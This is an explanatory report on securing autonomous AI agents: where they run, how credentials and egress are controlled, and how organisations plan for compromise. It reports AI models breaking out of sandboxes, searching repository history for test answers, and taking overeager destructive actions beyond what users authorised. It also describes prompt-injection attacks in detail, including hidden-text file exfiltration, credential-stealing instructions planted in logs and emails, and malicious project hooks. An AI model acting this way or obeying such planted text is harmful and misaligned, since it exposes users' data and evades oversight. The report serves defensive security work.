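# Deploying autonomous AI agents: where they run, what credentials they hold, and how to plan for compromise

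## What an organisation must decide before it deploys an agent

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over many steps, to complete a task. An agent with access to a hotel's booking system, for example, can cancel a booking, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to do it. Companies and public bodies now connect agents to email, source code, customer records and live computer systems, because an agent without access can do little useful work. That access has grown quickly. In *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving its Claude models enough access to take down one of its internal services. It now treats that access as routine.

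A reviewer can roughly predict what conventional software will do because its developers set out its steps in advance. An agent chooses its next step based on what it has just read, some of which comes from strangers. An organisation therefore has to decide, before the agent starts work, how much the agent could do if something went wrong. Following a single request from start to finish shows where the organisation has choices to make.

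### From a request to an action

Suppose a support worker at an insurance company asks an agent to summarise a customer's complaint and draft a reply. The request goes to the harness, the program that calls the model in a loop. The harness combines the request with standing instructions and a description of each available tool to form the context, which is all the text the model will process. It sends the context to the model, which usually runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

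The model only produces text, so it cannot open a database. Instead, it writes a request, in a fixed format, to run the "read case" tool on a certain case number. The harness passes that request to the tool, which is a connector, meaning that it links the agent to another service. Many connectors do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for offering tools and data to agents. The connector contacts the company's case-management system and presents a credential, a secret such as a password, API key or token that lets its holder use a system. The case-management system checks the credential and returns the record. The harness adds the record to the context and calls the model again. The model may then request the customer's policy or earlier letters, and each request follows the same steps until the model produces a draft.

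The affected system receives a command and a valid credential, but little information about what the worker intended. The credential grants access without establishing which actions anyone authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for heads of security, bases much of its advice on this distinction.

Many agents also write and run code, for example to extract a table from a scanned attachment. This code can do whatever the computer it runs on permits, so organisations run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network connections the code can reach. A harness does not provide this isolation by itself, as OpenAI warns, but a product may include both a harness and a sandbox.

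Egress control governs what may leave the sandbox. It is usually a proxy outside the agent's environment that all traffic must pass through and that forwards only requests to approved destinations. If a malicious file leads an agent to send customer data to an unknown server, the proxy blocks the request regardless of the model's output. Anthropic's guide to deploying Claude Code, its coding agent, describes the limits of the simplest version. That proxy reads only the destination name supplied by the sandboxed program and does not decrypt the traffic, so code inside the sandbox can sometimes disguise where a message is going. The agent can also still send data to any approved destination.

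### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's engineers classify the risks by source. One source is the user, whose malicious or careless requests the agent carries out exactly as given. A careless user might run a destructive command without understanding it, or tell the agent to skip a check that has become annoying.

A model can also do harm that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task, and search a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models misread situations less often, but they also find more ways around restrictions, including ones that nobody thought to write down.

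OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the model's safety report, describes tests of this kind of failure in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, confusingly similar files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes at a rate of 3.4%, compared with 18.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A written policy telling the model when to stop and ask the user lowered the rates to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. OpenAI built these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates do not carry over to everyday work, but they do show that a written instruction is a weak barrier against some of the most serious mistakes.

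Outside attackers are the third source. They can attack the software around the model in conventional ways, or they can use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads to make it act for them. Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. An attacker sends an email with hidden text that tells the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to a given address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need a password or a particular victim, and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

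The weakness follows from the loop described above. The worker's request and the customer's complaint reach the model as text in the same context. Training teaches a model to give them different weight, but it doesn't put a barrier between them like the one between two accounts on a computer.

### How far better models help

One remedy is to train models to ignore planted instructions, and developers have made fast progress. Late in 2025, a very strong attack from the security-testing firm Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported. By May 2026, Anthropic estimated the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after a hundred adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from each failure. Gray Swan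 also ran that benchmark, though the two tests may differ in some details.

Newer figures come mainly from a Gray Swan benchmark that grew out of public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose team includes members at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, describe the competition behind it. Contestants wrote attacks against leading models. Gray Swan kept about 1,800 attacks that worked well across several of these models, and now replays them against new models that are coding, using tools or operating graphical programs.

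*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, plants attacks in long office tasks, modelled on attacks that the firm's researchers have found in practice. It covers Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Model | Test | Attacker's success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, adaptive attacks | about 0.1% (1 attempt), 5–6% (100) | Anthropic |
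| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, fixed attacks | 0.4% (1), 3.6% (10), 4.8% (15) | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan, fixed attacks | 0.1% (1), 0.7% (10), 1.0% (15) | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, fixed attacks | 8.5% (15) | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach, k=5 | 2.4% ± 2.2 | PromptArmor |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach, k=5 | 7.6% ± 3.8 | PromptArmor |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach, k=5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 | PromptArmor |

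For a single attempt on Astra there is also OpenAI's internal test, in which an automated attacker got through on about 0.2% of queries.

An attacker who can make more attempts is more likely to succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%, that is 9.5% for a hundred attempts and 63% for a thousand. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the risk. It predicts that attacks on Opus 4.5 would succeed 99% of the time within a hundred attempts, but the measured figure was 63%, presumably because some scenarios resist attack however often the attacker tries. Still, an attacker can make a thousand attempts by sending one email to a thousand inboxes, which costs almost nothing.

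A fixed list of attacks also overstates a model's resistance, because a real attacker can invent new ones. Anthropic therefore ran a second test with an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then got 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Fable 5.1, the model with the 1.0% in the table, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Detectors that inspect incoming text for planted instructions cut this to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. Anthropic reasonably says the set-up deliberately favours the attacker, since a real attacker would not know the target so well and would risk discovery with each failure. But in the same test without the detectors, the attacker succeeded in only 7 scenarios against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, so resistance does not simply rise with a model's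 general ability.

The optimists' best result is for agents that operate a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. That is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The same article gives an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's general benchmark after 15 attempts, while Anthropic's September card gives 4.8%. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results, which probably explains most of the difference. In the table, Claude does far better than Astra on Gray Swan's benchmark but slightly worse on PromptArmor's, where the margins of error overlap.

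A tenfold fall in the success rate of attacks means far fewer incidents, and 0.1% may be acceptable for an agent that can only read public web pages. But Anthropic separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. Training lowers the likelihood, while each new permission raises the potential damage. Organisations have reason to give a better model more access, so the expected loss can grow even as attacks succeed less often. Training influences what an agent tends to do but doesn't limit what it is able to do, and it gives little protection when the harmful instruction comes from the agent's own user. Limits on the environment work regardless of the source. If a credential never enters the sandbox, a careless user, a misbehaving model or an attacker cannot extract it from there.

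### What an agent can reach, and what it can complete

OpenAI's guide gives three measures of the damage an agent could do. The reachable surface is everything open to the agent: the records and systems it can get into, what it can do there, and where it can send information. The effective blast radius is the harm the agent could still do with every enforced control in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The word "effective" matters because Anthropic also describes a *theoretical* blast radius, which grows with every permission, whether or not a control restricts its use.

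OpenAI applies the measures to an agent much like the one at the insurance company. The agent summarises customer cases and drafts responses, which gives it a broad reachable surface because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. The natural safeguard is to have a person approve each message before it goes out. This limits what the agent can send, but the agent still reads the records, and approval does not close any other path by which the data could leave.

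An attacker could plant an instruction in a complaint telling the agent to look up other customers and include their details in a web search. The agent opens the records because its credential covers every case in the system, and it runs the search because searching needs no approval. The query sends the details to an outside server. The agent then drafts a polite, proper reply, and the reviewer finds nothing wrong and approves it. The approval step has worked as designed, but the data left several minutes earlier, so rejecting the draft would not have prevented the leak.

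In OpenAI's terms, the maximum completed effect of this agent was disclosing any customer's record, not just drafting a bad letter, because no independent decision stood between the reading and the search. To reduce that effect, the company has to limit the credential to the case at hand and close or filter the search tool. The same planted instruction would then lead, at worst, to misuse of one customer's file and a bad draft for the reviewer to catch. Approval of the message itself is still worthwhile if reviewers read what they approve, but people who face many approval prompts tend to stop reading them.

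These limits rest on security principles that are older than language models. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its present task needs. Zero trust builds on this. Its standard statement is *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which OpenAI's guide cites first among its frameworks. Under zero trust, the system does not trust a request merely because it comes from inside the company's network. It judges each request separately and grants as little access as it can, on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside. With agents, the threat may be a program that the company itself installed and gave a valid credential. Designers who assume compromise plan from the start for the agent to follow the wrong instructions.

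### Four design decisions, and who makes them

Where the agent runs determines what it can reach if it is compromised. Operating-system restrictions on an ordinary computer are quick to set up, but the sandboxed code still shares the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, and a flaw there could let the code escape. Standard containers, which give a program its own view of files and network, share the kernel too. A virtual machine has its own kernel but is less convenient, and Anthropic cautions that its safety depends on the quality of the software that runs it. The company remains responsible for securing any connector inside its own network, even if the harness that calls it runs on a provider's servers.

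The organisation must then decide how much access the agent's credentials allow and whether the agent holds those credentials. OpenAI advises against passwords and keys that last for months or that several agents share, and prefers short-lived tokens for one task and one resource. A credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that adds credentials to approved requests, can keep them away from the agent altogether. The agent then cannot steal the credentials, though it may still misuse the access they provide.

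Data boundaries depend on which permissions an agent holds together. An agent that can both read confidential files and connect to the web can leak what it reads, though either permission may be harmless without the other. An organisation that approves tools one at a time will miss this risk, and it can also miss later changes, such as an update that lets a read-only connector write.

The organisation must also plan how it will respond if an agent is compromised. Stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. A token that the agent has passed to another service may stay valid after the agent stops, and cancelling a credential does not halt work already under way. Responders need a way to stop the agent and a way to revoke its authority. They also need records that trace each action and its result to the agent that acted and the person who assigned the task.

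The fifth question, which affects the other four, is who decides. Part of the answer depends on the contract. A provider that operates the platform takes on more of the responsibility for securing the service and keeping customers isolated from one another, while the customer decides who may use the agent, which data it may reach and what authority it holds. The organisation must settle the rest internally. The security team may control the network rules while another department owns the customer records and a third wants the agent deployed quickly, so each decision needs a named owner. OpenAI recommends an inventory that records each agent's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The person or organisation that deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does, regardless of who runs the servers.

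## Anthropic's three products: a cloud container, a developer's computer and a virtual machine

Anthropic chose a different place to run an agent for each of three groups of users. Claude.ai, its chat service, runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code works directly on a developer's computer. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, launched in January 2026 with a virtual machine on the user's desktop. In its May 2026 account, Anthropic explains the designs and describes several attacks that got past them.

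### What the agent can reach in each

When a claude.ai user asks for a chart of some sales figures, Claude writes a small program, which runs in a container that exists only for that session. The program can use temporary files but cannot access the user's computer. Because ordinary containers share the machine's kernel, Anthropic adds gVisor, a layer that intercepts the program's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself. Malicious code would have to break through gVisor first, and even then it would have only limited access to the real kernel, according to Anthropic's deployment guide. The agent can do the user little harm except through connectors the user has linked. Anthropic worried more about protecting its own infrastructure and keeping customers' sessions separate. The drawback is that the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot work with files on the user's disk.

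Claude Code would be of little use under those limits. A coding agent has to edit a project, install packages and run tests, so it works with the developer's own files, command line and network connection. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely, and the only real safeguard was that it had to ask the developer before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic later added an operating-system sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A command inside the sandbox can read most files on the computer, but it can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and it starts with no network access.

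Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could read the developer's SSH keys, which give access to remote servers, and send them out. Without the file limit, it could tamper with the computer's files, escape the sandbox and reach the network.

Most Cowork users cannot read shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their judgment. The first version ran in a full virtual machine. On the user's computer, it could access only the folder the user chose to share and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the computer's keychain. A hijacked agent could still ruin the shared folder, so Cowork also offers read-only sharing and a mode in which the agent can write but not delete. The shared folder may contain symbolic links, which point to files elsewhere.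 The software must follow each link before checking the path, or the agent could use it to reach files outside the folder.

The three designs compare as follows, with Cowork as it stood in May 2026:

| Product | What the agent's code can reach | What enforces the limit | Start-up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Temporary files; connectors separately | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Container start | No lasting workspace or local files |
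| Claude Code | The developer's files, command line and network, less with the sandbox on | The developer's approval; operating-system sandbox | Almost immediate | The user must understand commands |
| Claude Cowork | The shared folder and approved domains; connectors separately | Virtual machine and network proxy | Full boot of a virtual machine | More can fail; security software cannot see inside |

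Virtual machines can start quickly. Anthropic says that Firecracker, a stripped-down system for running small virtual machines on servers, can boot one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Cowork instead started a full Linux system on the user's computer, using virtualisation software supplied by Apple and Microsoft. The system sometimes failed to start, which later forced a redesign.

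### How well people review an agent's actions

Claude Code's original design depended on the developer reading each prompt. Within weeks of launch, users were paying less attention, and Anthropic found that they approved roughly 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands that an attentive reviewer would also approve.

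An experiment in the same August article gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about five in six testers who saw the command early in a session approved it. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Some would probably have been more careful with their employer's code, but they would have to be much more careful for approval to be a dependable safeguard.

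People are willing to refuse an agent when they can judge what it proposes. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

A sandbox limits the damage a command can do, so more commands can run without a permission prompt. This cut prompts by 84% among Anthropic's own staff, but that figure is not evidence that successful attacks fell. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default and restricts only shell commands. The agent's file tools, local connectors and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) all run outside it. Sandboxed commands can still read credential files unless someone has listed those files as off limits. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, with approval required in most modes. If the sandbox cannot start, commands run without it. Administrators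 can prevent these last two problems by forbidding unsandboxed retries and making Claude Code refuse to start without its sandbox.

Anthropic's other solution was to have a model handle most approvals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this mode, in which a classifier checks risky actions before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and everything the agent has read, so that neither a plausible excuse nor a planted instruction can influence the decision. A fast first pass blocks anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second pass reviews the blocked actions and reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones.

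The complete system missed 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, one agent told to clean up a project's old branches tried to delete the copies on the shared server. The 17% represents about nine misses in only 52 real cases, so the data are consistent with a true rate between roughly 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

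In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. It stopped 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that it allowed. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

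Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If an agent attempted five overeager actions and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each, it would miss at least one about 61% of the time. The classifier is a good replacement for a person who approves everything, but a company still needs a boundary to contain the actions it misses.

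How strong that boundary should be depends partly on the user. Anthropic gives the example of the command `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file whose name ends in ".tmp" in the current folder and its subfolders. A developer can work out what the command does and knows whether the files matter, but an accountant who asked for a tidier folder can only guess. An approval prompt would make the accountant responsible for the deletion without making it any safer. For such users, Anthropic wants a boundary that is always on, with no exceptions for them to approve.

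Developers can tolerate a weaker boundary, but too much friction leads them to look for workarounds. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start with permission prompts switched off. Experienced users also approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they interrupt the agent more often while it works. Supervising by interruption is reasonable with one agent, but it gets harder as the commands grow more complicated or the user runs several agents at once. The August results suggest that Anthropic originally trusted developers too much, since developers who can understand a command may still approve it without reading it.

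For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore treats the shell sandbox alone as insufficient. It recommends running all of Claude Code, including its file tools, connectors and hooks, inside a container, a virtual machine or a wider version of the operating-system sandbox. It rates the setup effort as low for the wider sandbox, medium or more for a container, and high for a virtual machine.

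### Project settings that ran too early

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several flaws in Claude Code. Three of them involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything, when the boundary was not yet in place.

A developer might download a stranger's project to review a proposed change, not knowing that the stranger has added a hook, a command that runs automatically, to the project's Claude Code settings file. When the developer opens the project, Claude Code should ask whether to trust the folder before acting on anything inside. According to Anthropic, it read the settings first, so the stranger's command ran before the question appeared.

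In *Caught in the Hook*, the security researchers Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe what appears to be the same flaw differently. They planted a hook that opened the Calculator app. When the trust question appeared, they clicked "Yes, proceed", and the Calculator opened with no further prompt, although the wording had led them to expect one before any command ran. The right repair depends on when the hook ran. Making Claude Code wait for an answer would be enough if the hook ran before the question, but would change nothing if it ran afterwards, because the developer had already consented without understanding what the consent covered. By their account, Anthropic fixed this flaw with a clearer warning, which again depends on someone reading it.

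Their other two attacks did run before the developer consented to anything. In one, the project's settings approved its own connectors in advance, and Calculator opened on top of the unanswered trust question. In the other, the settings changed the address where Claude Code sends its model requests. Claude Code began sending requests before the developer had answered, and each one included the developer's Anthropic API key, which the attacker would have received. The key could also open files that colleagues had stored in the same shared workspace. Anthropic fixed the hook flaw in 36 days, the connector flaw in 19 and the API key flaw in 61.

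Anthropic now waits for the user's answer before it processes a project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the open internet, even though the files are on the local disk. The shell sandbox would not have contained the malicious hook, because hooks ran, and still run, outside it with the user's full access. Trusting a folder is therefore still a serious decision unless the whole program runs inside a container or virtual machine.

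### The phishing exercise

In a controlled attack on the company's own staff in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee asking for help with a task and attached a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step told Claude to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their credentials, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

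This result is very different from the low rates at which attackers now succeed by hiding instructions in web pages and documents. Those rates come from tests of whether a model can ignore an instruction from someone other than its user. Here the user had typed or pasted the instruction, and the classifier had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic points out that a human contractor would have followed the same script. Better training might make a model more suspicious of such a step, but people sometimes have good reasons to move credentials, and a model that always refused would get in their way.

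Anthropic concludes that only the environment can reliably stop this attack. A file boundary would keep the credentials out of the agent's reach, and egress control would block the message to the unknown address. The shell sandbox controls egress by default but lets commands read credential files, so the developer has to add the Amazon file to the list of protected ones. If the attacker's address is new, the sandbox may prompt the user to allow it, and an employee who has just pasted in a stranger's instructions may well agree. An organisation can avoid that risk by setting the list of approved domains centrally and blocking all others without a prompt.

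Anthropic has since added a rule to auto mode against sending secrets outside the company, even at the user's request. The rule should cover the February prompt, but it still relies on a model to recognise what the command does.

The researchers then shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat system, until someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string of text to the thread to detect whether an agent picked it up. Any company that investigates attacks on its agents could make the same mistake by including a working prompt in an incident report that its agents can read.

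### A leak through an approved domain

Cowork's virtual machine did have egress controls. Its proxy blocked almost every outside address but allowed api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's API, which Cowork needed to work. In January 2026, two days after Cowork launched, PromptArmor published a way to steal files through that address. Anthropic describes the same attack without naming who disclosed it.

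PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack on a user who has shared a folder of confidential property documents with Cowork. The user finds a Word file online that claims to teach Claude how to analyse such documents, and gives it to Cowork. Hidden in the file, in 1-point white text, are instructions to upload the largest file Claude can find to Anthropic's file storage, using the attacker's API key. Claude runs the command, and Cowork never asks the user for approval. The proxy lets the request through because the address is approved. The uploaded file, which contains financial figures and partial social security numbers, ends up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

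The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model, but PromptArmor also extracted customer records through Claude Opus 4.5, which resists planted instructions better. Another researcher, Johann Rehberger, had found the flaw in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged the report without fixing the problem.

Every component had worked as configured, but the rule approving the domain assumed that it had a single purpose. Anthropic's API runs models and also stores files for anyone with an account. The API key in the request determines which account receives the file, but the proxy was checking only the destination. By approving the domain, Anthropic had unintentionally allowed the agent to upload files to any Anthropic account. It now treats each entry on a list of approved domains as permission to use everything available at that address. Similarly,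 a company that approves a code-hosting site so its agent can download libraries may also have allowed the agent to publish the company's code there.

Anthropic's own advice sometimes overlooks the risk that an attacker can receive data through an approved domain. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, its deputy security chief, Clinton (2026), calls egress control the strongest defence against planted instructions, because an attacker has nowhere to send the data if the agent can reach only domains the company chose. The Cowork attack is a counterexample, since the attacker had an account on a domain the company had chosen.

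Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that intercepts and inspects requests to its interface. When Cowork starts a session, its virtual machine receives its own token. The new proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it blocks requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere on the agent's behalf.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. But code that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy, and only two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms would survive such a takeover. The fix also covers only one domain, so the same problem could arise if an administrator approves another service where strangers can open accounts.

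Anthropic draws the broader lesson that home-made software is a likely place to find flaws. Its virtual machines, gVisor and the kernel's own filters all held, while the proxy it had written itself let the data out. The lesson is useful, but a well-tested commercial proxy with the same rule would have passed the same request, so organisations have to examine the rule as carefully as the software that applies it.

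### The harness leaves the virtual machine

In Cowork's original design, everything ran inside the virtual machine, including the harness, so no outside program could exempt a command from running there. This was a security advantage over Claude Code, where a program outside the sandbox controls which commands must run inside it. A persuasive planted instruction, or a tired user clicking to approve, can cause that program to let a command run outside the sandbox.

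But if the virtual machine failed to start, nothing else started either, and the app froze. Anthropic therefore moved the harness onto the user's computer and kept only the agent's code in the virtual machine. Claude could then still answer when the virtual machine failed, and could help diagnose the fault. Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine, because they were hard to audit there and tended to break when it updated. Some also needed a database or other program on the user's computer.

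Anthropic says the change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the code that Claude runs. It does limit that code, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the harness also reads and writes files in the shared folders and fetches web pages, and it does both outside the virtual machine when it runs on the user's computer. A permission system in the app now has to restrict those actions. That system is Anthropic's own software, the kind that Anthropic says deserves the most suspicion. The change weakened security more than Anthropic suggests, though it may well have been worth it because the product otherwise sometimes failed to start.

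The virtual machine caused a different problem for companies' security teams. Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors each employee's computer for signs of an attack, such as a program opening files it has no reason to use. When these teams evaluated Cowork, they found that their EDR software couldn't monitor what the agent's code was doing, because the isolation that confined Claude to the virtual machine also blocked the software from inspecting it. From outside, the virtual machine looked like a single process.

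Logs fill part of the gap. In May, Anthropic said that administrators could retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledged that this was not a substitute for live monitoring. By July, Clinton described a stream of every tool call, with its parameters and the user's identity, which a company can send to its own monitoring system. Cowork was not yet in the Compliance API, through which companies collect Anthropic's formal activity records, but Anthropic has since added it. EDR software still cannot see inside the virtual machine. A log of tool calls can show that Claude ran a script, but it won't necessarily show every file the script opened or every program it started.

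Weaker isolation can make an agent easier to monitor. On a developer's computer, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses an operating-system sandbox, so its commands run as ordinary processes that EDR software can watch. OpenAI (2026) describes how it combines EDR records with Codex's own logs to monitor its staff's use of the agent. When EDR raises an alert about unusual activity by Codex, another AI agent looks up the user's request, the approvals and the tool results in Codex's logs. It then tells the security team whether the activity looks like normal work, an honest mistake or something worse. With Cowork, a company has the agent's logs but not the EDR records. A company that must monitor every process may therefore reasonably prefer an operating-system sandbox, despite its weaker isolation.

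### Cowork in the cloud, and Codex

Since May, Cowork sessions have moved by default from a virtual machine on the user's computer to Anthropic's servers. On individual plans, the only tasks that still run on the user's computer are those that began there before 6 October 2026. Companies can keep their existing desktop deployments. Anthropic is also merging two of the three products, Cowork and ordinary chat, on individual plans.

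In the cloud, the harness and the agent's code run in a temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The sandbox has no route into the customer's internal network. All its traffic passes through an external proxy that code in the sandbox cannot reconfigure. For large organisations, the sandbox has no network access by default. The only credentials it holds are tokens that expire within hours. If the agent needs a local file, it has to request it through the Claude app on the user's computer, which opens only folders the user has connected.

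This removes the most fragile part of the old design, since no virtual machine has to start on an employee's laptop, and work continues when the laptop is closed. But any local file the agent opens now goes to Anthropic's servers for processing, whereas the old design ran the agent's code on the user's own machine. (The model was never local, so whatever Claude read already left the computer.) The new design also has smaller drawbacks. Cowork discards working files that Claude doesn't hand back, a session can't switch between cloud and computer after it starts, and local files are unavailable when the desktop app is offline. EDR software still can't monitor the work, because it no longer happens on a computer that the software protects.

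Codex also comes in local and cloud versions, with different defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the local version runs in a sandbox by default, with no network access and permission to write only in the current project. Claude Code users have to turn their sandbox on. Codex needs approval to act outside its sandbox's limits, either from the user or from a reviewing model if the user has chosen one. Actions within those limits need no extra review.

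Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to compare the automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex in July. Planted instructions succeeded in none of 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. This comparison overstates the effect of Claude Code's reviewer, because the Claude models failed only 0.09% of the time with all permission checks off, which left auto mode almost nothing to catch. For GPT-5.6 Sol, switching from full access to the reviewed mode cut the rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The testers also left out both companies' own browser protections, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

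In the cloud, Codex splits each job into two phases. During set-up, the container can use the network and any secrets the customer has supplied, for example to install private packages. OpenAI then removes the secrets before the agent starts and, by default, cuts off the network. If the agent later follows a planted instruction, it has no set-up secrets to leak and, with the network off, no connection for sending data out. This suits tasks whose needs are clear in advance. An agent that has to query a live service partway through needs network access again and a way to authenticate.

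## Claude Managed Agents: keeping credentials away from the agent's code

When an agent does need a credential partway through its task, someone has to decide where to keep it while the agent runs. Anthropic changed where it keeps credentials in Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service for developers that it launched in April 2026. The customer specifies a model, instructions and tools, and Anthropic runs the harness and, by default, the sandbox. The original design left credentials within reach of the agent's code, and a redesign moved them out of reach.

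### One container for everything

At first, each session ran in a single container that held the agent's credentials, the harness, the sandbox where Claude's code ran, and the session log, which records every message, tool call and result. This was simple to build because the harness could edit files directly and Anthropic didn't have to design connections between services.

Developers often do the same with ordinary software, putting keys in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Any code in the same environment can read them. This is reasonable when the developers wrote all the code, but an agent writes new code during its task, after reading text that may come from strangers. Anthropic explained in *Scaling Managed Agents* that an attacker only had to plant an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then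 use the tokens found there to open new sessions without the original session's restrictions and give them work.

Ubl and Arora (2026), in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, describe how such an attack might work. An agent investigating a fault reads a log file. Among the error messages, an attacker has claimed that the billing service has moved and offered a command to test the connection. The command sends the machine's SSH key and Amazon credentials to an outside address. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in the container, because the agent, its code and the credentials all share the same level of access.

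Anthropic considered it insufficient to issue narrower tokens, an obvious way to limit what a thief gains. Narrowing a token relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with it, and that assumption may become false as models improve. For example, an agent with a seemingly harmless token that can only propose code changes might notice that each proposal starts an automatic build with wider access.

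This is a good argument against relying on narrow tokens alone, but they are still worth using because the service that checks a token enforces its limits however clever the model is. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* advises customers to grant the minimum permissions. Even the minimum can be broad, since the document lists the same permission, `repo`, for copying a private repository and for proposing changes to it.

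Anthropic had other reasons to abandon the single container. If the container failed, the session was lost. From outside, engineers could not tell a bug in the harness from a dropped connection or a dead container. To find out, they had to open a command line inside a container that often held customer data, which in practice meant they couldn't debug it. Customers who wanted Claude to work on systems in their own private networks had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

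### Separating the harness, the log and the sandbox

In the redesign, the harness runs outside the container and calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending the tool's name and an input and receiving text in return. If the container fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can try again in a new container. The session log is also a separate service. The harness records each event there as it happens, so if the harness crashes, a replacement can read the log and continue from the last entry.

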